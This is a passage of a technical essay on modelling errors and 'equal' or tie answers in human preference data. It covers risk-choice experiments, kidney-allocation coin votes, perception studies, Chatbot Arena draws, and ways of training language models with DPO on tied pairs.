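The true floor may be lower than these estimates because the pooled models give everyone the same attitude to risk. A very cautious person's sincere choices can then look like large mistakes, which the models can account for only as noise or flips. Fitting a separate model to each person avoids this problem, but Keffert and Schweizer warn that a small number of answers may not be enough to distinguish a person's flip probability from their precision.

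The models also predict different error rates when one option is clearly better. With the pooled estimates, the standard model, which adds noise to expected utility, predicts that people choose a certain 2,000 kroner over a certain 3,850 about 10% of the time. Most of these errors come from graded noise and the rest from flips. The random-preference model predicts about 5%, all from flips. Counting the actual answers would show which prediction is closer.

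Some of the errors came from a few unusual people. Three participants always picked the safer gamble, and picked the smaller amount on all four questions where both amounts were certain. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being flipped, the chance that any of the 253 participants would get all four wrong would be about one in 600. Another three participants said they were indifferent on every question. The analysis counted each "indifferent" answer as half a choice for each option, so these six people would produce an error rate of 1.8% on the obvious questions even if everyone else answered perfectly.

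A single λ therefore describes this group badly. Giving each person their own flip probability solves the statistical problem but can produce absurd interpretations. For the three who always picked the safer gamble, the best fit describes each as someone who loves risk and always chooses the opposite of what they want. They more likely did not engage with the questions or always chose from the same side of the list.

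At the other extreme, 38 participants gave answers that a model without any errors could explain. Luck could account for this even if everyone is prone to slips. With a constant flip probability of 5%, about 55 of the 253 people would have no flips in their 24 or 40 answers. Ordinary noise on close questions would make some of those 55 inconsistent, bringing the expected number closer to 38.

In four of the five models, giving each person their own precision and flip probability made little difference to estimated risk aversion, which changed by less than 0.2 for at least 199 people. In the fifth, the standard model of additive noise on expected utility, only 89 people's estimates stayed that close. The size of utility differences in that model changes greatly with risk aversion, so a single precision cannot suit everyone.

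None of the five models clearly fitted best. When each person had their own error parameters, the standard model gave the best fit for 99 people and the random-preference model for 102, counting ties. These data support allowing for flips, but they aren't enough to determine whether the remaining noise affects the value of each option or the person's preferences.

### What agreement between raters can and cannot reveal

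AI developers often report the rate at which two raters agree. In *WORLDJEN*, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) collected 2,696 pairwise votes from seven annotators on 750 pairs of videos to rank six video-generation models. The annotators agreed 66.9% of the time on average.

This is a high rate of disagreement, but it doesn't reveal λ. If agreement means that two annotators chose the same video, any of the following would produce the same figure:

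- Every pair has a βd of 1.33, and annotators err only through graded noise.
- Annotators click at random 42% of the time and otherwise always pick the better video.
- A third of the pairs are obvious, and annotators toss a coin on the rest.
- Nobody makes mistakes, but on each pair 21% of people sincerely prefer the video that the others reject.

If the second explanation is right, a training method should give a surprising vote much less weight, but if the fourth is right, doing so would discard the preferences of a minority. Asking the same annotator twice would help separate disagreement between people from individual error.

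Comparing models that differ widely in quality would also help estimate λ. Inbasekar and colleagues found that human votes sorted the six models into three clear tiers. If annotators agree almost perfectly when they compare a video from a top-tier model with one from a bottom-tier model, λ must be small. This test would be imperfect, since even a good model sometimes produces a bad video. The published data set includes the individual votes and the annotators' confidence in them, so researchers could also check whether agreement levels off among confident votes.

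### When both options are far from what the person wants

Errors could also persist because a large difference is hard to judge, as in the ideal-point model that Nadagouda and colleagues proposed in May 2026. If D(A) and D(B) are the squared distances of the two options from the person's ideal, then

P("A") = Φ( [D(B) − D(A)] / (σ₀√(D(A)² + D(B)²)) ),

where σ₀ sets the amount of noise and Φ here is the logistic curve. The denominator grows with the distances, so it can cancel out the effect of a larger utility difference.

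Suppose two shades of blue lie h units either side of a midpoint, and someone's favourite shade is one unit to the right of that midpoint. The utility difference between the two shades is 4h, so it grows as they move apart. The table compares this model, using σ₀ = 0.3, with a Bradley–Terry model that matches it at h = 1.

| h | Utility difference | Bradley–Terry: picks the better shade | Distance-dependent noise: picks the better shade |
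|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 58% | 71% |
| 1 | 4 | 97% | 97% |
| 3 | 12 | 99.995% | 92% |
| 10 | 40 | almost 100% | 71% |

When h = 10, both shades are far from the ideal, and the person finds the choice as hard as when the shades were almost identical. Dissimilarity alone does not make the choice this hard. If one shade is exactly the person's favourite, the error rate is 1/(1 + exp(1/σ₀)) however far away the other one is, which gives 3.4% when σ₀ is 0.3 and 0.005% when it is 0.1.

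A constant λ cannot reproduce this pattern, because it would make the error rate fall to a floor and stay there, whereas here the rate rises again towards 50%. A system that treated these errors as random clicks would also give too much weight to answers about pairs of unattractive options.

Nadagouda and colleagues assume in their model that error rates rise with distance. Their experiments compared methods of choosing questions, using synthetic data, summaries of Reddit posts for one randomly chosen user, and a simulated robot. These experiments do not establish that real error rates follow this pattern.

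### Questions that would separate the explanations

The existing evidence favours a small floor. The kidney study suggests a λ of at most about 2% for screened participants answering easy questions, while the pooled Danish estimates of 5–10% probably include some genuine differences in preference. The Danish answers also give good reason to doubt that everyone has the same rate. An average λ of a few percent is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it could be too low for hurried, unscreened raters.

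A better study would vary the size of the difference separately from how easy it is to see. The table shows how often a renter would pick the worse flat under each of four models. The renter values a minute at £10, β is 1/60 per pound, and λ is 4% where the model includes contamination. In the random-preference model, the value of a minute has a standard deviation of £3.26. The conflict model uses Flanigan and Si's thresholds from the earlier example, leaves out contamination, and assumes that undecided people toss a coin.

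| The worse flat | Graded noise | Graded noise with contamination | Random preferences with contamination | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 dearer, same commute | 46% | 46% | 2% | 50% |
| £360 dearer, same commute | 0.25% | 2.2% | 2% | 0.6% |
| £720 dearer, 36 minutes closer | 0.25% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 9% |

The £10 question tests whether people notice a small but obvious advantage. The £360 question measures the floor on the error rate, and about 220 independent answers would be enough to distinguish the two graded-noise models. The last question has the same utility difference as the second but requires a difficult trade-off, so more errors here would suggest that people struggle with the comparison itself. The researcher would first need a good estimate of what a minute is worth to each renter.

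Asking each person two obvious questions would show whether everyone shares the same error rate. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong. If everyone makes mistakes independently at that rate, 0.4 people in 1,000 should get both questions wrong. If 4% of people always click at random and the rest never make mistakes, ten in 1,000 should get both wrong. In the second case, the two questions would also help the system decide whose answers to trust, because someone who got both right would have a 1% chance of being a random clicker.

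## Does an "equal" answer mean that the two utilities are close?

Under a hard indifference band, an "equal" answer is very informative, but only if people give it solely when the two utilities are close. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) makes this assumption about the data used to train language models, where it takes a tie to reflect "legitimate indifference or equal valuation".

Someone might press "equal" because both options are bad, because they are torn, or because they don't want to be responsible for the choice. A system that takes such an answer to mean that the utility difference d is near zero assigns high probability to a claim the person didn't intend to make.

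### Coin tosses over a kidney

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 15 questions about which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each question gave the patients' ages, how much they drank and how many young dependents they had. One group of 62 people could choose a patient or "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to choose a patient.

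| Group | Votes for the majority patient | Votes for the minority patient | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |

The majority patient on a question is the one who got more votes. Both groups had the same majority patient on every question.

McElfresh and colleagues used these votes to test two common ways of handling undecided answers. Someone who discards the coin votes expects the remaining votes to split as they do when everyone has to choose. Someone who counts each coin vote as half a vote for each patient assumes that undecided people would otherwise pick at random. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* makes the second assumption about people who label tied chatbot responses.

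Discarding the coin votes gives the majority patients 89% of the vote, and splitting them gives 77%. In the group that had to choose, the majority patients got 83%. The study's chi-squared tests rejected both hypotheses (p < 0.01 for each), but they treated each person's 15 answers as independent, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than these p-values suggest.

About 71% of the undecided votes would have had to go to the majority patient to produce the 83%. People who chose the coin therefore leaned towards one patient on average, but they may have seen only a small difference between the two. In Rao and Kupper's model, the difference a person senses usually points towards the better option even when it falls inside the band, so a person who has to choose can follow it.

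The table compares this explanation with the other two. I added half a vote to every count because two counts were zero, then fitted Rao and Kupper's model separately to the three-answer votes on each question.

| What undecided people do when they have to choose | Majority share, all questions | Majority share, tenth question |
|---|---|---|
| Split like everyone else | 89% | 81% |
| Toss a coin | 77% | 64% |
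| Follow the difference they sense | 82% | 71% |
| Actual votes | 83% | 90% |

A soft band predicts the overall result well but does worse on the tenth question, the only one on which most people chose the coin. With about 60 people in each group, some of that gap could be luck, but McElfresh and colleagues describe a pair of patients that would produce this pattern. The patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who have to choose overwhelmingly pick the one who drinks less, but most would rather flip a coin if they can.

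These people can see the difference but don't think one drink a week should decide who gets a kidney. Their answers fit a band of differences too small to act on, rather than too small to notice. The two utilities may well be close, but it would be a mistake to assume that undecided people choose at random.

The wording of the option also matters. Unlike "equal", which is a judgement about the patients, "Flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney" describes a procedure. Someone could choose it because they consider a lottery fairer, even if they think one patient is somewhat more deserving.

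### Five models of why people choose the coin

In their second study, McElfresh and colleagues tested more directly which utilities lead to a coin vote. Each participant answered 40 questions about randomly generated patients. The researchers excluded people who gave a kidney to a patient who was already dead, which 12% of the group with a coin option did at least once. They also excluded 26 people who never chose the coin. These exclusions left 106 people in the group with a coin option and 132 in the group that had to choose a patient.

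They fitted five models to each person. In every model, each possible answer gets a score, and its probability is

P(answer) = exp(score) / (sum of exp(score) over the possible answers).

The table gives the scores for "A" and for the coin. The score for "B" is the score for "A" with the patients swapped. The threshold κ is fitted to each person, and uₙ is the utility from attribute n, such as age.

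| The person is undecided when | Score for "A" | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| The utilities are close | u(A) − u(B) | κ |
| The utilities are far apart | u(A) − u(B) | 2\|u(A) − u(B)\| − κ |
| Both patients have low utility | u(A) | κ |
| Both patients have high utility | u(A) | 2 min{u(A), u(B)} − κ |
| Neither patient is better on every attribute | smallest uₙ(A) − uₙ(B) | κ |

The first row is the indifference band. Its three answers have relative weights exp(d), exp(κ) and exp(−d), so it is Davidson's model with β = 2 and δ = exp(κ).

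In the fourth model, a coin vote is evidence about how good the patients are as well as how different they are. Suppose κ is zero and u(A) is 2 higher than u(B). The person chooses the coin 24% of the time if u(B) is 1, 47% if it is 2, and 87% if it is 4. The utility difference is the same in all three cases, but a system that assumes a band would take the rising number of coin votes as evidence that the utilities were getting closer.

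The researchers fitted each model to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on the other 20. The next table shows how many people each model fitted best, and the median log-likelihood per held-out answer, where values closer to zero are better. For comparison, it includes a standard logit, random answering and a small neural network.

| Model | Best fit, coin allowed | Held-out fit, coin allowed | Best fit, had to choose | Held-out fit, had to choose |
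|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 29 | −0.85 | 26 | −0.47 |
| Far apart | 11 | −0.90 | 31 | −0.47 |
| Both low | 8 | −0.88 | 1 | −0.56 |
| Both high | 22 | −0.83 | 1 | −0.55 |
| Neither better on everything | 0 | −0.95 | 2 | −0.58 |
| Standard logit | 5 | −0.90 | 4 | −0.55 |
| Random | 1 | −1.10 | 6 | −0.69 |
| Neural network | 30 | −1.15 | 61 | −0.49 |

Among the interpretable models, the band was most often the best fit for people who could choose the coin, but for only 29 of 106, and the "both high" model had a slightly better median score. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that close utilities explain indecision for only some people.

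The counts are too noisy to sort individuals into types. A gap of 0.02 nats per answer adds up to only 0.4 nats over 20 answers, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The neural network had the best score for 30 people even though its median score was worse than random answering, so it fitted some people well and others very badly.

When the researchers fitted a single model to 100 people and tested it on the wider group, the band scored −0.87 and the "both high" model scored −0.94. With a group of 20 people, the "both high" model did better, scoring −0.86 to the band's −0.90. The neural network did best on the larger group, at −0.77, but it doesn't explain the coin votes. A band is therefore a reasonable first guess for a population, but a poor way to infer what a particular person meant.

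The results for people who had to choose are less informative than they look. McElfresh and colleagues point out that the "close" and "far apart" models beat the standard logit even for these people. In both models, the scores for "A" and "B" differ by 2d, while in the logit they differ by d. The search kept every utility weight between −1 and 1, so these two models could represent people who were up to twice as precise. This could explain their advantage without any hidden indecision, and would also explain why they scored the same despite their opposite accounts of indecision.

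### "Can't tell" in perception experiments

Perception researchers know how different the two stimuli are, so they can check whether "can't tell" answers occur mostly when the stimuli are nearly equal. Nobody can check this directly for utilities.

*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) models an observer who compares two stimuli and is undecided when the sensed difference falls within a band. The model also allows for response errors, so it combines a band with contamination. *Does time ever fly or slow down?* uses a similar band for judgements of duration. Its disturbances are normal, as in the Glenn–David model, but unlike in that model, the edges of the band need not be the same distance from zero.

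García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana argue that forcing observers to guess mixes up what they perceive with how they respond. Suppose a tone and a light last equally long, the tone comes first, and an observer says that the first one lasted longer on 61% of trials. If the sensed difference has a standard deviation of one and the observer is unsure whenever it falls between −0.5 and 0.5, they would be unsure on 38% of trials. Guessing "first" on 80% of those trials would produce the 61%. But an observer who guesses evenly would also reach 61% if the tone seemed longer by 0.33 on average.

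The three-answer format separates these cases. The observer with the guessing habit would answer "first" 31% of the time, "can't tell" 38% and "second" 31%. The observer to whom the tone seems longer would give these answers 43%, 36% and 20% of the time.

An observer who perceives both durations correctly but needs less evidence to say "first" than "second" could also produce 43%, 36% and 20%. Swapping the order helps to distinguish this bias from an effect of the tone, because only the bias would still favour "first" after the swap. Researchers often pool the two orders instead of comparing them. In the guessing example, the observer picks the tone 61% of the time when it comes first and 39% when it comes second, so the pooled figure is 50% and doesn't show the bias.

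A band can show up even when observers have to guess. *Stuck on a Plateau?* examines judgements about which of two visual signals appeared first. The curve can have a flat stretch in the middle, as we would expect if people guess when the signals are too close together in time to tell their order. However, the paper also presents a model in which the flat stretch has a different cause, so a flat stretch alone does not establish a band.

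*Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* found evidence against an undecided state. It compared the indecision model with a model that has a single movable cut-off and no such state. After a penalty for extra parameters, the cut-off model did better in 18 of the 19 sets of answers that showed a response bias. It did better in all 19 when the indecision model's band was centred on zero.

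This is good evidence that a shifted cut-off can explain these biases. It is weaker evidence that observers are never undecided, because the observers could give only two answers. A band of indecision has little detectable effect on forced choices, so a criterion that penalises extra parameters will often reject it even when it exists.

### Draws between chatbots

On the website Chatbot Arena, users send a question to two anonymous language models and either vote for the better response or call a draw. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that the two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together.

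Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this practice on three sets of votes covering about 160,000 comparisons of text, search and image-reading models. Draws made up 30–40% of each set. The researchers ran four rating systems through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating them. They ran each system twice, once updating the ratings after every vote and once leaving them unchanged after draws.

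Ignoring draws improved prediction accuracy by a relative 0.5–3.0%, depending on the rating system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Discarding the same number of votes at random produced no such gain. The improvement was largest for Elo, the chess rating system, and smallest for TrueSkill, which already models draws with an indifference band.

Tang and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 to rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 queries on a scale from zero to five. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The closeness of the two models' ratings made little difference. Only the 10% of comparisons with the largest rating gaps had noticeably fewer draws, and even there draws were 0.89–0.96 times as likely.

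They conclude that draws mostly do not show that two models are equally good. The two responses may still be equally good. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris. The user's "draw" is then correct about the responses, but it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence about the models' overall ability.

A small example shows the size of this error. Suppose two models give equally good responses on the 40% of queries that are easy, and model A has an advantage of βd = 2 on the rest. If users follow Rao and Kupper's model with θ = 3, a draw has a 58% chance of coming from an easy query. A's average βd across all queries is 1.2. A Bradley–Terry fit estimates it as 0.85 if draws count as half-wins and 1.43 if they are discarded. Discarding draws gives the closer estimate here, although it is too high, and preserves more of the difference that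 matters on hard queries.

There is also evidence that ties become more common as models become more evenly matched. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) looked at pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all the pairs and 21.1% among those where neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. Across all the pairs, the correlation between the tie rate and the winning margin was −0.575.

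The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Lee averaged over many queries for each pair of models, which removes most of the variation between easy and hard queries. Tang and colleagues looked at individual votes, where that variation can hide the effect of the models' ratings. The very different tie rates also suggest that different answers counted as ties in each data set.

#### Does a better model of ties rescue them?

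A defender of draws can object that Tang and colleagues used rating systems that handle ties crudely. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* tried a more flexible approach on about 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes, of which 20.4% were ties. In the usual Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, one parameter sets how common ties are for all 129 chatbots. The new model gives each pair of chatbots i and j its own value,

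ηᵢⱼ = gᵢ · φⱼ + gⱼ · φᵢ,

where gᵢ is a short list of numbers fitted for chatbot i and φᵢ is a list fixed in advance. In Rao and Kupper's model, η is the half-width of the band. The table gives the typical error in the number of ties predicted for each pair, measured on votes left out of the fit.

| Fitted numbers per chatbot | Rao–Kupper error | Davidson error |
|---|---|---|
| None (one value for all pairs) | 67.4 | 70.0 |
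| 1 | 74.3 | 42.7 |
| 10 | 32.1 | 31.4 |
| 20 | 66.4 | 73.4 |

The error fell by more than half with ten numbers per chatbot, but with 20 the model overfitted and the gain disappeared. The improvement also depends on the measure, because these errors give more weight to frequently compared pairs. When every pair counted equally, a standard measure of the gap between predicted and actual probabilities was almost the same for the Rao–Kupper model with ten numbers per chatbot (0.0317) as with one band for all (0.0316).

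These results show that one band does not fit every pair of chatbots, but they don't explain why some pairs tie more often. Two chatbots might give similar answers or attract easier questions, and the model doesn't include the information about queries needed to tell these causes apart. The choice of model made little difference to the ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.96 across 30 versions.

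### What training on ties can tell us

Developers often discard tied responses before training with DPO. Several studies have tried to use them, and most found that this helps.

Chen and colleagues extended DPO to handle ties, using the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They treated the best and worst translations as a pair with a clear preference, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tie. For summaries, they trained a model with ordinary DPO and treated the pair with the smallest implied reward difference for each prompt as a tie.

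Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the winner chosen arbitrarily or by a slight margin, made the results worse. The two new versions avoided this loss and kept the language model closer to its starting point. They were also better at recognising ties. On held-out translations, ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 33% of ties and 87% of clear pairs under the Rao–Kupper rule. The version trained with ties and that rule correctly classified 72% of ties and 75% of clear pairs. The paper's 2025 conference version also reports improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

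These ties were close by construction, so the experiments show that the method works when "equal" means "close". No person pressed an "equal" button, so the results aren't evidence of what people mean by it.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, also used Rao and Kupper's formula, with a band of 0.5 on the implied reward difference. Most of their ties were pairs of responses that GPT-4 had scored equally. They trained two language models on sets of 20,000 pairs with different shares of ties, then had GPT-4 Turbo score the models' answers to the open-ended questions in MT Bench.

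| Share of ties in training | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, TODO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO beat DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, including both with no ties (first row). In those two, the only difference is that TODO trains on −ln σ(m − 0.5) instead of −ln σ(m), which trains the model to favour the preferred response by a larger margin. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the shape of the loss, not from what "equal" means. Mistral scored best without ties, but each tie replaced a clear pair, so its lower scores with ties could also come from having fewer clear pairs.

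Guo and colleagues also ran one test on human votes from Chatbot Arena. TODO predicted 76.8% of held-out preferences correctly when it trained without ties, and 78.5% when 17% of the training data were ties. With the same change, DPO's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. This is better evidence that human ties contain useful information about other preferences, but the gain is small. If the test set had 1,500 pairs, as it did for their main data set, each of these percentages would have a standard error of about one point.

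Cho and colleagues checked their method's tie weight against an independent measure of closeness, the gap between a pair's original quality scores. The weight was higher on the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps than on the fifth with the largest, as expected of an indifference band. They warn that these scores are an imperfect measure of ambiguity, and the check used no human reports of indifference.

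*When Labelers Stay Silent*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, lets labellers declare a tie when they cannot reliably tell two responses apart. It found that small AI models with this option could provide better training data than larger models or human experts who had to pick one response. The authors attribute this to respecting each labeller's "resolution limit", which is another term for an indifference band.

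The method then sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad". This is useful because an answer of "equal" doesn't indicate how high the two utilities are. The utility difference could be zero between two excellent responses or between two terrible ones, but a developer would want a model to produce more responses like the excellent ones and fewer like the terrible ones.

An indifference band can improve training even when it misrepresents the rater. A loss for ties limits how strongly the language model learns to favour either response on pairs where a forced label would mostly be noise. This can help whether the rater was indifferent, torn or unable to understand either response, but researchers have to ask the rater something else to find out which.

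### Questions that would test the band

An indifference band is most plausible when people judge a single quality, understand both options and lose nothing by choosing. It is less plausible when people decide who gets a kidney, because they may want to avoid responsibility, or when they rate long technical responses that they cannot assess. Even on the same task, people differ widely in how often they answer "equal". Among the experts who compared Chinese paintings for Zhao and colleagues, the share of ties ranged from zero to 25.7%, and experts who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. Those experts may have had wider indifference bands, or they may have used ties to avoid hard judgements.

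A researcher can test whether the utilities are close by improving one option slightly and asking again. Suppose a renter whose indifference band has a half-width of £30 calls two flats equal. A rent cut of more than £60 on flat A must then make them choose it, wherever in the band they started. A torn renter may need a much larger cut. In Flanigan and Si's model, with the earlier thresholds, someone torn between saving £300 and saving 30 minutes is still torn after a £70 cut, and only chooses flat A after a cut of about £200. Real answers are noisy, so a researcher would need to repeat this test with many pairs.

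Improving both options by the same amount tests whether "equal" answers depend on how good the options are, as well as on how close their utilities are. If both rents fall by £200, the utility difference stays the same, so an indifference band predicts no change in the share of "equal" answers. That share should fall if people are undecided because both flats are bad, and rise if they are undecided because both are attractive.

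Researchers can also ask undecided people which option they would pick if they had to. If people choose by a pure coin toss, their answers should split evenly, whereas under a soft band they should lean towards the option that other questions show to be better. *SAM Audio* (2025), a paper on a sound-separation system, reports that adding a preference tie-breaker to its listening tests increased agreement between raters. Random tie-breaking would not increase agreement, so many raters probably had a slight preference. However, the tie-breaker also made raters score the two recordings further apart, so it may have helped create some of the differences it measured.

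More specific buttons would also help. The annotation form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) separates "Tie", for equally good responses, from "Both bad / cannot judge". The second label still covers both people who know that both responses are wrong and people who have no idea, so a test of the band would need to split that label as well.

A researcher could test the effect of the wording by showing everyone the same pairs of patients and varying the third answer. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would be offered "equally deserving", and the other half "flip a coin". If 20% choose "equally deserving" and 35% choose "flip a coin", at least some of the coin votes come from people who would not call the patients equally deserving.
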